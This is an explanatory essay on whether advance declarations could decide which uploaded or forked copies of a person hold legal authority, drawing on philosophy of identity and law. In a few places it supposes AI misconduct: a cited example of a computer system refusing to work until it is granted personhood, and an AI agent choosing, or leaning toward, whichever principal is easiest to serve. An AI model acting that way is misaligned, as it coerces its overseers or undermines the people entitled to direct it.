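# Advance directives and legal instruments that decide which copies of a person hold authority

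## Copies of a person and documents that speak for a later time

People often sign documents meant for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. A patient may refuse a ventilator years before falling ill, and a parent may leave a house to a child. If human minds could be copied into software, a person might also want a document, here called the declaration, stating in advance which later copies may give instructions in their name to a bank, a doctor or an AI that manages their affairs. Nobody has yet copied a human mind, and the declaration has no settled legal form. The only evidence about how it would work in practice comes from related law on living and dead people, so any claims beyond that evidence rest on argument.

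A "copy" of a person can be an upload, a fork or an edited copy. An upload is a running software copy of a particular person's mind, made by scanning the brain. A fork is one of two or more copies that share a past and then live separately. If someone starts the same upload on two computers on Monday, by Friday the two forks share a childhood but have lived different weeks. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) explains that anyone can duplicate a saved state, but duplicating a life already under way forks it, because each copy then takes in its own events. An edited copy is one whose memories, values or abilities somebody has deliberately changed. A fork may or may not be edited. An upload that nobody edits still changes as it learns, much as people do, so it can be hard to decide which copies count as edited.

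A mind clone is built from records of a person instead of a brain scan. The term comes from the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, whose essay *What Are Mindclones?* describes a "mindfile", the stored record of a person's memories, beliefs, feelings and values, and "mindware", the software that runs and updates it as a working replica of the mind. Rothblatt expects a person and their mind clone to synchronise most of the time, and holds that they remain one person even if they stop and go separate ways. Several readers disagreed in comments under the essay, one arguing that a clone becomes someone else as soon as a few neurons are wired differently. The dispute matters less than it seems to anyone taking orders from both, because contradictory orders are no easier to follow when they come from one person in two places than when they come from two people.

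### How far copying has come

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three steps that an upload would take, drawn from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom: scan the brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a working model, and run the model on a large enough computer. Researchers have managed the scan only for small animals. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the largest brain map so far, of a male fruit fly with just over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it remains out of reach.

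So far, even the fly's brain has only been mapped. In early March 2026, according to the brain-emulation group Carboncopies, the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems announced that the company had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes that claim. Eon ran a simplified model of the fly's brain, read out a small hand-picked set of its neurons, and used them to send commands such as "turn left" or "groom" to a virtual body that already had the software to walk and groom. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) would have produced much the same video. Researchers at the University of Washington made the point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They wired a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained the connection between them, and the fly walked. One reviewer objected that the worm's circuits also produce rhythms, so the result may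 not be wholly meaningless. Still, it makes behaviour harder to trust as evidence that a copy is faithful.

The field is also small. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and it does not cover the preservation of personality. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 promises a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a model trained on scans of roughly 100 people over five years, which would not be a copy of any one of them.

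People already use chatbot replicas. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI double on his interviews, public writing and internal messages, and made it available to more than 1,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Start-ups build similar doubles of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings, as CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reports.

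How closely a replica matches a person depends on the test. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested replicas built from two-hour interviews, using a scale where 1.0 means predicting a person's survey answers as well as that person repeats them two weeks later. The replicas scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for software that knew only each person's demographics. On economic games, the replicas scored only 0.66. Such figures call for caution because, according to *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a model can keep its average error low by predicting how people in general answer, even if it captures little about the individual.

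Copies look more convincing when tested in conversation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot on ten years of one author's messages and had the author's friends and colleagues chat on a set topic with two hidden partners. When the partners were the chatbot and a human friend imitating the author, the judges picked the chatbot as the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the partners were the chatbot and the real author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance. The judges did not reliably tell the chatbot from the author, but the study cannot show that they are unable to.

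None of these replicas competes with its original for authority. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, define such a system as a representation of a person, "not the person", and want its powers limited to stated purposes and revocable at any time. In their invented example, a designer named Maya has a double that commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. This is a nuisance, and perhaps an expensive one, but nobody in the example doubts that Maya may overrule the double, whereas an upload might dispute her authority by claiming to be Maya.

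### Why nobody has had to ask which body is the principal

In law, an agent is someone authorised to act for another person, the principal. Banks and courts routinely check who the principal is by comparing signatures, passports and faces. These checks catch impostors because at most one living body can be the principal. Many people might claim to speak for a company, and company law has long had rules about which of them do, but nobody has needed such rules for a human being.

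AI has begun to strain this arrangement from the agent's side. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that AI systems copy, split and merge, and have no single body that would let anyone say which system holds which goals. They argue that the law must at least tie every action of an AI agent to some human principal, which they call "thin" identification. *Distributed Human Identity* (2026) similarly suggests that if a robotic copy of someone signs a contract, responsibility may have to be traced to a human source. Both proposals end with a human being whose identity is not in doubt. With uploads it could be in doubt, because several claimants might share the name to which a contract is traced.

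An AI agent told to obey a particular person would have to decide which copy to obey sooner than a court would, because it has to act on instructions as they arrive. Most AI agents already serve more than one principal, typically a developer, the organisation that deploys them and a user. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats conflicts between these principals as partly a choice about whose interests come first, which engineering alone cannot make. The paper also distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A corrigible agent therefore needs some test of legitimacy. Today that test usually relies on a role and a password, but two forks of the same person could know the same password.

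Even a single principal can give conflicting commands at different times. *why should corrigible agents favor the present* starts with a principal who orders apples on Monday and oranges on Tuesday. The AI agent should buy oranges, but it is surprisingly hard to say why, because by Tuesday the principal may have forgotten things they knew on Monday. The essay's tentative answer is that a principal must keep the ability to correct the AI agent, so the later of two conflicting commands must eventually prevail.

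That answer assumes one person moving through time. After a fork, several copies can give commands at once, so if the latest command prevails, a copy could keep control by repeating itself every minute. The essay also leaves open whether a command can bind an AI agent to ignore later commands. Whether a declaration that shuts out edited copies would be such a command depends on who counts as the principal. If an edited copy is still the principal, the declaration tells the AI agent to ignore the principal's own later commands. If it is not, the AI agent is merely ignoring a stranger, and the question does not arise.

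### Four instruments that already reach into the future

The declaration most closely resembles an advance directive, which sets out a person's own instructions about future care, mostly medical. The patient gives these instructions while still competent, and they bind doctors and carers only when the patient can no longer make the decision in question. Refusals generally carry more force than requests. A doctor must respect a valid refusal of a ventilator, for example, but need not provide whatever treatment the patient asked for.

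A power of attorney covers dealings with the outside world, such as selling a house or running a bank account. The person who signs it, called the principal, authorises an agent, who must act loyally and within the powers granted. What the agent properly does binds the principal, so someone who buys the house keeps it. The power usually begins when the document is signed, though the principal can postpone it until, for example, a doctor certifies incapacity. An ordinary power lapses when the principal loses capacity, so people planning for dementia sign a "durable" or "lasting" one, which continues. Both kinds end when the principal dies.

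To create a trust, a settlor transfers money or land to a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary on the settlor's terms. The beneficiary can go to court if the trustee breaks those terms. A trust takes effect once the trustee holds the property, whether during the settlor's life or after death through a will. Because a trust can run for decades after the settlor dies, some people who arrange to have their bodies frozen put their wealth in one, hoping to collect it if they are revived.

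A will has no effect until the person who made it, the testator, dies. Until then, the testator can revoke or rewrite it while mentally competent. After the testator's death, it binds the executor, who pays the debts and distributes what is left.

Signature, incapacity, transfer and death can all trigger provisions in a trust or power of attorney, and each is an event in the life of one body. Someone drafting such a document could add copying as a trigger, but no existing form contains a rule for choosing between two claimants who both remember signing, so the drafter would have to write one.

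### Ada, B and C

Suppose Ada, who is 60 and in good health, owns a house and some savings and has an AI agent that runs her affairs. She signs a declaration stating that any faithful upload of her inherits her authority to direct the agent, but that no edited copy does.

Some years later, while her mind is still sound, Ada has her brain scanned, and a company starts an upload, B, from the scan. The scan leaves Ada alive, unlike today's brain mapping, which begins by cutting the brain into thin slices. Ada then develops dementia. Meanwhile, somebody forks B and edits the fork, C, to take more risks.

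One morning the AI agent receives three instructions about the house. Ada wants to keep it and stay where she is. B wants to sell it and pay for a good care home. C wants to sell it and put the money into a start-up. B and C both remember signing the declaration, but Ada may not.

On a quick reading B wins. C is an edited copy, and the second rule was written for C. But Ada put nothing in the declaration about her own authority once an upload existed, or once she was ill, and she left both "faithful" and "edited" undefined. B has by now lived for years as software and may have drifted a long way from the woman who signed. C could reply that a single adjustment to its appetite for risk is a smaller change than that. So who counts? (Whether B simply is Ada is a separate question, and perhaps not one that any document can answer.)

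Someone also has to decide which copy holds authority. Courts are slow, and the company that runs B has a commercial interest in pleasing its customer. If the AI agent decides, it is choosing its own principal.

Another question is who may change the rule. Ada could have revoked the declaration at 60, but it is much less clear that she can do so now, or that anyone should stop her. If B holds her authority, that authority might include the power to remove the second rule and admit C.

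Several parties have a reason to tamper. Whoever paid for C's edit would like the edit to pass as ordinary growth, and a relative who expects to inherit the house may want B declared unfaithful. The AI agent talks to Ada every day, knows what frightens her, and could find one of the three much easier to work for than the others.

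## Whether a declaration can settle identity or only authority

Ada wrote that any faithful upload "inherits" her authority, which could mean three things. She may have been stating her belief that the upload will be her and so will own what she owns. She may have been setting a convention that everyone is to count the upload as her. Or she may have been granting the upload a power, as she might grant one to a nephew or a solicitor, without taking a view on who the upload is.

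The difference matters when someone objects to Ada's declaration. A report about identity can be false, and a convention depends on other people following it. A grant of power mainly requires that the authority was Ada's to give.

### Reporting who B is

Suppose Ada meant her statement as a report of fact. Then signing it made no difference, because either B is Ada and had her authority from the moment the company started it, or B is not Ada and the statement was false. At most, the document is evidence of what Ada believed at 60, before B existed.

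Numerical identity is also a strict relation. If Ada and B are both the woman who signed, then Ada is B. But Ada wants to keep the house and B wants to sell it, and Ada sits in an armchair while B runs on a server. On the ordinary understanding, they are therefore different people, and at most one of Ada, B and C is the signer. Ada is the obvious candidate because she never left her body.

B's sincerity does not change this. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, imagines a customer whose brain is destroyed by a scanner and whose upload announces, "It's me. I made it." The announcement is equally consistent with a successful transfer and with a dead customer and a convincing robot. Walker's answer is that uploading preserves a person as a type but not as a token. Two printed copies of *Hamlet* are one play (the type) and two books (the tokens). Walker thinks preserving the type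 may be worth losing the token. Sameness of type is less useful for deciding who controls a house, because every unedited fork of B would be the same type and could make the same claim.

### Why signing cannot turn B into Ada

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks nobody can make a statement about identity true by decreeing it. *Relativism and Persistence* (Olson 1997) describes a woman named Jane whose atoms are torn apart by a machine, which then arranges new atoms elsewhere in exactly the same pattern. People in her community judge that Jane has died. Visitors from a place where everyone travels this way judge that she has survived. If survival depends on how people think and talk, both groups are right, yet one group is denying what the other asserts about the same woman. "Our words and thoughts don't have magical powers," Olson writes, so anyone who wants both groups to be right has to explain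 how their statements can both be true.

He considers several ways to do it, all of them hard to accept. We could deny that people strictly exist, as we might say that an army is only soldiers under one command. If every soldier were replaced, Canadian law might recognise a new army and American law the old one, and neither would be mistaken. Few people will want to say that they themselves don't strictly exist. We could instead give up plain identity, so that Jane and the woman who steps out of the machine are the same person by one standard and different people by another, and we could no longer ask whether they are simply one person or two. Or we could suppose that many overlapping people were sitting in Jane's chair all along, some able to survive the machine and some not, and that each community uses the name "Jane" for a different one.

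On that last option, a decree by Ada would change whom the name "Ada" picks out, but it would not prolong anyone's life. *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time* (Merricks 2001) makes the point more bluntly. We could make the sentence "Zeus exists" true by using it to mean that 1+1=2, but Zeus still would not exist. Robert Nozick held that people's ideas of themselves partly determine what they can survive. Yet in a passage that Olson quotes, even he says we are unwilling to treat our own survival as a matter of stipulation, though he allows that we may have to decide which of two ships is the original.

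### What conventionalists claim instead

Some philosophers hold that survival depends on people's attitudes and practices, a view usually called conventionalism. The name suggests something people could vote on, and Kristie Miller warns in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* that it can mislead. Conventionalism can mean that who counts as a continuing person varies with the practices of a time and place, such as planning for one's own future or regretting one's own past. Braddon-Mitchell and West, in *Temporal phase pluralism*, go further and allow that one sequence of "person stages", roughly a person at successive moments, can make up several persons at once.

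The fullest reply to Merricks, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's *How to be a Conventional Person* (2004), compares persons with nations. If everyone abandoned the treaties, borders and loyalties that make up a nation, the land and its inhabitants would remain but the nation would not. Similarly, they argue, a conscious human being with no plans, no concern for any future self and no sense of owning a past would be a living organism but not a person. Merricks had called this consequence unacceptable because he thought a working, conscious human body was surely enough for one of us to exist. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept it and deny that it is a problem. That may be harder to accept in Ada's case, since dementia could take from her the plans and concerns that, on this view, make her a person.

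Even if they are right, a signature achieves little by itself. They imagine a law declaring that brown-haired people are not persons. Nothing would happen to them on the day it passed. Any effect would come slowly, as others stopped praising and blaming brown-haired people, and brown-haired people stopped caring about their own futures. Ada's declaration would similarly depend on her family, her bank and B itself starting to treat B as Ada.

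Ada's declaration may still have some bearing on identity, though. *How to be a Conventional Person* distinguishes settled conventions from unsettled ones. Everyone agrees that someone survives when body and mind continue together. When one continues without the other, as in uploading, existing practice gives no answer, and people can decide the matter "almost at will". Wagner (2022), in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, argues that stories about teleporters and splitting people teach us nothing about actual people, because our concept of a person developed in a world where people do not split. But if uploading ever became real, the same reasoning would suggest that our current concept is not suited to it. People would need a new practice, and a declaration like Ada's might help to start one.

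In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that identity depends mainly on a person's own attitudes, above all on whose experiences she anticipates as hers. In their example, Martha steps into a teleporter as if it were a train, while Phyllida believes that it would kill her, and each is right about herself. But neither can choose her attitude at will. A declaration can therefore record that Ada already anticipates B's experiences as her own, but signing it cannot make her do so.

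Mark Johnston, whose 1989 essay started much of this literature, has since abandoned this view. In *Surviving Death, Again*, Johnston (2024) holds that survival depends on a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind, the persistence of an individual "embodied will". He also objects to versions of conventionalism that give weight to attitudes formed later. If C's present conviction that it signed the declaration could make C the signer, the number of people sitting at Ada's desk that day would depend on an edit somebody made years afterwards. Johnston thinks it should depend only on facts up to that day. This rules out appealing to C's later convictions but not to Ada's own hopes at 60, though there may be other problems with relying on those.

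### Parfit, and how much of Ada is left

Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. He argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, which is how much of a person's memory, beliefs, desires and character carries over. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explain why by imagining a teleporter that makes mistakes. A small error might change a traveller's favourite ice cream, and a large one might turn an astrophysicist into a flat-Earther. Somewhere between a trivial error and a total one, whether the same person arrived becomes what Parfit called an empty question. We could know everything that had happened and still have no answer, because there would be no further fact to discover.

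Karpus and Strasser extend the idea to chatbots and other digital replicas. They leave open whether connectedness requires consciousness. If it does not, even a replica that feels nothing could carry a "sliver" of someone's personhood. If it does, such a replica can only pass the person's influence on to other people, much as a book can. They acknowledge that, on their view, parts of Jesus and Muhammad would seem to live on in their followers, and that a reader might take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. They also want replicas to disclose how strongly they are connected to the original, but concede that this would be hard to measure.

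Braddon-Mitchell and Miller report that Parfit suggested a threshold for strong connectedness on such a scale, which is at least half the number of psychological connections that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every adult. C might well have that many connections to the woman who signed, and so might B if it has not changed too much, but Ada, who has advanced dementia, might not.

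Parfit's claim does not imply that she has lost her house, because it concerns what a person has reason to care about in her own survival, not what she owns. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reject his separation of identity from what matters, since on their account the same-person relation just is a relation that we care about in the right way. But they too make it a matter of degree, while a bank must either accept a signature or reject it.

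People can make workable arrangements without settling the question of identity. Strasser and several colleagues built a chatbot from the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who consented on the condition that no third party would get access to it and that it would not outlive him. They deleted it after he died, as Karpus and Strasser report in a footnote. Neither the conditions nor the deletion depended on how much of Dennett the chatbot contained.

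### Giving a power without saying who anyone is

Merricks, who opposes conventionalism, describes how a property dispute can be settled without resolving the metaphysical question. The heirs of Theseus want his ship back from a stranger, but every plank has been replaced over the years. If there were many candidate ships there, some of which Theseus had owned and some not, it could be up to us to decide who has rights over the one in the harbour. Merricks doubts that we can do the same for persons. If our continued existence doesn't depend on convention, he thinks it is a mistake to treat our identity as conventional, even for practical purposes.

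Conferring a power gets round this doubt, because it does not treat B's identity as anything. Ada could write that the program a named company starts from her scan of 3 March may instruct her AI agent about the house, so long as nobody has edited it. B fits the description and C does not. C can go on insisting that it is Ada, and nothing in the clause contradicts it. Ada keeps her own authority as well, since a principal who authorises an agent does not normally give up the right to act for herself. She and B may still disagree about the house, but she could have added a line saying whose instruction prevails. (Whether present law would let software hold such a power is another matter.)

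However, Ada could have given the same power to a neighbour, so B's having it is not evidence that B was owed it. If Ada had never signed the document, B would have no grounds for complaint, or at least none that the document could support.

The loss matters in practice when B needs money for itself. Suppose B proposes to sell Ada's house to pay the fee for running B. If B is Ada, she is selling her own house to stay alive. If B has only a power to act for her, it is an agent using its principal's property for its own benefit, which the duty of loyalty forbids unless Ada has allowed it. That power would also end when Ada died, presumably just when she most wanted B to carry on. People who hope to be uploaded probably want a copy that is legally more than their agent. Rothblatt's proposed certificates for mind clones aim to provide that status, but they depend on an authority willing to issue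 them.

### Three authors, three declarations

Before the scan, only one person could write a declaration for Ada, but now there may be three. B could write one, signed as Ada, saying that only software copies count, because the woman in the armchair can no longer follow the argument. C could write another, also signed as Ada, saying that an edit doesn't disqualify anyone who is happy with it.

The standing problem is the question of who is entitled to say who counts, and conventionalism makes it harder. On the account that Braddon-Mitchell and Miller favour, an earlier phase of a person can rightly regard a later one as herself while the later one rightly regards the earlier one as somebody else. It is enough that the earlier phase cares about continuity of mind and the later one about continuity of body. B could therefore come to regard the woman who signed as somebody else, while C, whom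 the signer tried to exclude, could regard that woman as herself. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that there is then no fact about who the person is, except from the standpoint of one phase or another. That may be true, but an AI agent holding three instructions still needs a way to decide what to do.

Longenecker, in *Community-Made Selves*, argues that the community should have a say in what "I" refers to. In his example, Orin grew up among people who think teleporters kill. He moves to a place where everyone travels by teleporter, falls unconscious, and is teleported to hospital. The man who wakes up believes that Orin is dead, calls himself Jurgen, and tells his friend Seika that he is less than a year old and never went to school. Seika can ask him to talk as everyone else there does, and he can ask her to adopt his usage. Longenecker thinks they have to negotiate, because nobody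 has sole authority over this, even for his own use of the word.

It is a reasonable account of a conversation between friends. In the case of Ada's house, it would involve her relatives, her bank and the company that runs B. They all belong to the community, and some of them stand to gain. Longenecker is also discussing what words refer to, and agreement about that would not by itself transfer a house.

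Still, the original declaration has a better claim than the other documents. It dates from before the scan, so it belongs to the past that all three claimants share, and it is the only one that none of them wrote against the other two. This gives outsiders a place to start, though it does not make the declaration's rules wise, or binding on a copy that has changed its mind. The date of the scan also matters, because if Ada amends the declaration a week later, B will not remember the amendment and can fairly call it Ada's alone. Anything she wants all the later claimants to recognise as their own should be in place before the scan.

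If the original document confers a power, it can also name who may amend it, so that later papers from B or C carry only the weight it allows them. But B can claim to be Ada, and so to be entitled to revoke what Ada signed. This raises the question of identity again, and Ada cannot prevent that by adding another sentence, because B would claim to revoke that one too. Someone else has to treat one claimant as the principal without being certain, and have a way to correct mistakes.

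### The legally dead who come back

Courts can already settle a missing person's legal status without establishing whether the person is dead. In England and Wales, the Presumption of Death Act 2013 requires the High Court to declare a missing person dead if it is satisfied that the person has died or that nobody has known them to be alive for at least seven years. On the second ground, the judge need not believe that the person is dead. Once the time for appeal has passed, the declaration binds everyone for all purposes, so the missing person's marriage ends and the heirs can inherit.

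If the missing person returns, the court can revoke the declaration, but this does not revive the marriage or automatically return property. The court may make any order about the property that it considers reasonable, though normally not if the application comes more than five years after the declaration. Anyone who bought property from the heirs in good faith keeps it.

An Ohio court declared Donald Miller dead in 1994, some years after he disappeared. He later came home, and in 2013 he asked a judge to reverse the ruling. The judge refused because Ohio law allowed only three years to undo it. Miller remained legally dead, although he was sitting in the courtroom and nobody there doubted that he was alive.

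The same separation could help with Ada, B and C. A legislature could let a court treat B as holding Ada's authority after a fixed procedure, without having to find that B is Ada. The statute could include a way to reverse the decision and protection for anyone who bought the house in the meantime. But Ada could not bring this about alone, because a private document cannot oblige a stranger to treat B as its author. A missing person's status binds everyone because a statute provides for it and a court has heard the evidence.

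When Miller came home, everyone agreed about which fact the earlier ruling had got wrong, but the comparison fails here because no similar event would show that B had not been Ada. Lawyers already disagree about whether a person revived after being frozen would be the same person in law. A court could more easily discover that somebody had secretly edited B or started it from the wrong scan. Ada could list such edits and errors in the declaration as grounds for taking the power away from B, and a judge could check for these without deciding who B is.

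## Legal status proposed for uploads and mind clones

Ada could write a clause that gives B power over her house, and a judge could check whether B fits the clause's description. But only a legal person, such as a nephew or a bank, can hold that power. A program currently cannot, and no legislature has said whether an upload would be more than a program.

Writers have proposed treating a copy as property, a new person, a dependant whom the original supervises, or the same person as the original. Ada's declaration would not need to grant B authority if the law already treated B as Ada, and it could not do so if B were property.

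### Property, unless the law changes

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law had ruled on AI systems, it had classed them as objects, which hold no rights and owe no duties. None of those rulings concerned a scanned human mind, so B's lawyer would argue that they don't apply to B. If B were also classed as an object, someone else would have to hire that lawyer, because an object can't hire one.

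The Institute for Family Studies brief *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) recommends treating AI in general as a tool and applying ordinary product-liability law to it. If courts extended that approach to uploads and B sold the house for too little, Ada's family would look for a defect in the product and sue the company behind it.

In *The Law Of The Upload*, Marinotti and Lubin (2024) use the Amazon comedy series *Upload* to explore what life as property might be like. In the series, people pay to become data and code that others can edit, reset or delete. A shorter version from 2021, JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, applies existing law to the hero, Nathan, who accepts the upload company's terms while dying. His upload cannot make contracts or earn money, and his girlfriend controls what it buys, wears and eats. The company owns whatever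 the uploads create, which Marinotti and Lubin compare to a 2020 case in which a court in Shenzhen gave Tencent the rights in stories written by an AI program it had built.

Marinotti and Lubin's point about contracts matters most for Ada. Nathan's signature binds his upload, but the upload cannot sue if the company breaks its own terms. They think a Californian court would uphold those terms. To defeat a standard-form contract there for unequal bargaining power, the terms must also be overly harsh or one-sided, and a court that does not regard uploads as persons would not count their mistreatment. That conclusion may not follow, since Nathan was a living person when he signed and a judge might consider how harsh the terms were to him. Even so, Ada will have signed both her declaration and the company's terms, and the terms may permit the edits that her declaration is meant to prevent.

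Ownership could also work in Ada's favour. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of AI replicas made from their personal data. These replicas are closer to mind clones than to uploads. If the same rule covered uploads, Ada would own B and could forbid anyone to edit it, which a grant of authority would not let her do. But her heirs would own B after her death, and if B has a mind, they would own somebody with her memories of their childhoods.

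In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) describes how owners might alter uploads' minds to remove aggression or depression, then put the uploads to work as servants. A family that "just can't let go" could switch a dead relative on for birthdays and holidays and off afterwards. Muzyka also considers giving uploads some rights without making them persons, much as the law protects livestock. Such a law would forbid harmful alterations and limit when anyone could dispose of an upload. He thinks a law like this is fairly plausible because lawyers tend to connect personhood with having a body and human parents. The law might have prevented the edit that produced C, but B would still be unable to hold a power.

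### Tests that a copy could pass

In *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard imagines a university's computer system announcing that it is now a person. It offers 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep, and refuses to work until the university agrees. Hubbard proposes judging such claims by behaviour alone. The system must interact with its surroundings and show complex thought and communication. It must also have a sense of itself, care about carrying out a plan for its life, and be able to live in a community on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. Hubbard argues that anything that passes this test should own itself, unless there is a very good reason to refuse.

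B would probably pass, and so would C, because a taste for risk doesn't stop anyone from having a plan for life. Passing could therefore free C from whoever paid for the edit, but it would not settle whose instruction Ada's AI agent should follow. Hubbard accepts that a purely digital copy of a human might qualify, but he leaves open whether the law would regard the copy as the same person as the original, whether the copy could demand support from the original, as a child can, and whether the number of copies would be limited.

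Martin's *Three Prong Bundle Theory* proposes a newer test for legal personality, meant to cover uploaded humans as well as language models. It treats personality as a bundle of rights and duties. For a given right, a court would ask whether the claimant can understand it and choose to exercise it, can carry the duties that come with it, and can be made to face consequences for failing to meet those duties. Martin adds the last question because courts have rarely had to worry about it with humans and companies. It would matter with B, because if B misused its power over the house and had no assets of its own, Ada could win in court and recover nothing.

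Alexander and colleagues would first settle what kind of person a court is dealing with. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, because they are useful, and it can dissolve them. In the paper's example, a court might dissolve Grandpa's art supply business. Non-fictional persons, such as Grandpa and other human beings, exist already, and the law only recognises them. A court cannot dissolve them, and they have basic rights whether or not anyone finds them useful.

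A company would be a convenient legal form for handling copies, because its founders can specify which instance holds authority and whose debts survive if two systems merge. But the upload would not be the company. A human owner can run a business because he is already a legal person, whereas an upload would remain an object and humans would have to act for it, even if the company's charter told them to follow the software's decisions. Māori and government representatives similarly act on behalf of New Zealand's Whanganui River, but an upload, unlike the river, may well have opinions about its representatives.

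Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as legal objects. For some more advanced future systems, they tentatively prefer non-fictional personhood, which a state would register with an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. They reject most mixtures of fictional and non-fictional personhood. On their account, a declaration can't make something a person in its own right, because that depends on what the thing is like.

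If that is correct, Ada's declaration does not affect whether B or C is a person. C's edit would matter only if it had damaged the abilities that make somebody a person, and becoming more willing to take risks does not damage them. Ada can still refuse C any say over her house. B's certificate would record that B exists, but it would not make B the same person as Ada.

### One legal person in several bodies

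In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012), Martine Rothblatt argues that a person is their consciousness, which could run in several bodies, or in none, and still be one person in law. She begins with someone who has been declared dead and is later revived from stored records of their mind, perhaps in more than one version.

One route to legal status would be to cancel the death certificate retroactively. Rothblatt reasons that death means the irreversible end of all brain function, so if the mind's higher functions come back, they never ended irreversibly and the person never died. She compares a mechanical brain to a mechanical heart, whose owner everyone agrees is alive. The other route is to issue a new birth certificate, on the theory that a version started inside a computer was born there. Either way, she thinks every version should share one legal identity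 unless one of them seeks a separate one.

The first route does nothing for B, because Ada is alive and has no death certificate to cancel. Rothblatt's earlier essay, *What if the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), covers the case of a living original. Under its proposal, a mind clone would have to satisfy a government agency before it could share its original's identity. The original would have to swear that the clone had shown the same mannerisms, personality, memories, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values for at least a year. The stored records and the software would have to meet official standards. The agency might also require psychologists to vouch for the match, probably after meeting both for about an hour a week over a year.

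Ada's declaration could not replace that oath, because she signed it before there was any B to observe. She would have had to swear again after living alongside B for a year and before she lost capacity to dementia. B's own assurances would add little, because even a convincing robot would give them, as Walker's example showed.

Ada can no longer swear for C, and nobody else can, so C would be uncertified. *What if the Mindware Is Buggy* treats an uncertified copy as a child and its creator as the parent, who must look after it and may be held responsible for the harm it does. If whoever paid for C's edit counts as its creator, those responsibilities could fall on them.

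Certification greatly benefits a clone but also makes it vulnerable. The original shares in any rewards or penalties the clone receives, so B's debts would be Ada's. Rothblatt compares a clone's later drift from its original to mental illness. The original may send the clone for repair and, in the worst cases, end it painlessly. She says ending the clone would not be murder, because the shared identity lives on in the original.

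That is hard to accept for a copy that has lived apart for years. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, mentions the view that deleting a branch may be permissible so long as its memories persist. But Ada would have no memories of B's years as software. Rothblatt also says that the clone may do with the original whatever the original may do with herself. Read literally, this rule lets B decide what to do about Ada, whose mind has changed a great deal. Muzyka sees a similar danger when an upload has all the rights of an original in a coma. Switching off the original's life support might count as suicide, euthanasia or throwing away a faulty organ.

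### Being of two minds

Rothblatt expects readers to object that copies will soon have different experiences and become different people, and replies that a single person already lives with this kind of conflict. We say that we are "of two minds", or torn between heart and head, without concluding that two people are present. Our minds are also not quite the same as they were twenty years ago.

She is right that disagreement alone doesn't prove B is somebody else. But a woman who is torn about selling her house has to settle on one decision before she signs, whereas Ada and B can send opposite instructions on the same morning without either having to persuade the other. The comparison with past selves has the same weakness, because the woman of twenty years ago isn't present to disagree.

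The decision also affects Ada and B differently. If Ada were merely torn and chose to sell her home, she would move out herself, but if B sells it, Ada goes into a care home while B stays on its server. Agents owe a duty of loyalty largely because someone else bears the consequences of their decisions, and B would be in that position regardless of its certificate.

Rothblatt calls our single, constant identity a useful "fiction", and lawyers routinely work with such fictions. The law treats a company as one person even when its directors disagree, because rules determine who speaks for it. Rothblatt gives no such rules for copies, but a declaration could. It might require Ada and her copy B to agree before anyone sells the house, or give Ada the final say on where she lives.

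### Separating, and dividing the house

Rothblatt's 2012 article proposes that copies that no longer want to be one person could separate. A copy's legal representative would get psychological experts to certify that it had become different enough to count as a new person. The copy would then receive a birth certificate or perhaps a "beingness certificate", a new document for somebody who came into being other than by birth. Rothblatt compares this to no-fault divorce. One copy could also start proceedings against another, for example because the other was self-destructive. Rothblatt expects most copies to stay together.

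This is hard to reconcile with her earlier essay, which described the same drift as an illness for the original to treat. A copy that had changed might need to reach a court before its original sent it for repair. Expert evidence could also count against Ada, because she may now be the least like the woman who signed of the three claimants. B could then ask the court to give Ada the new identity and let B keep the old one. Ada could try to prevent this by writing in the declaration that no illness ends her own authority, but this would work only if a court were willing to follow it.

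Divorce courts also divide property, but Rothblatt does not say who would keep the house. One possibility Carboncopies raises is to give each copy an equal share of whatever the person owned at the moment of branching. Ada would then lose half her house on the day the company started B. When somebody forked B, C would take half of B's half, so anyone able to fork B in secret could take a quarter of the house from B. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Uploading (Who is Who?)*, also proposed an equitable division but suggested that people might arrange something else beforehand, or that copies might pool what they have. A declaration could then set the division, with equal shares only as the fallback.

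### Living alongside the original

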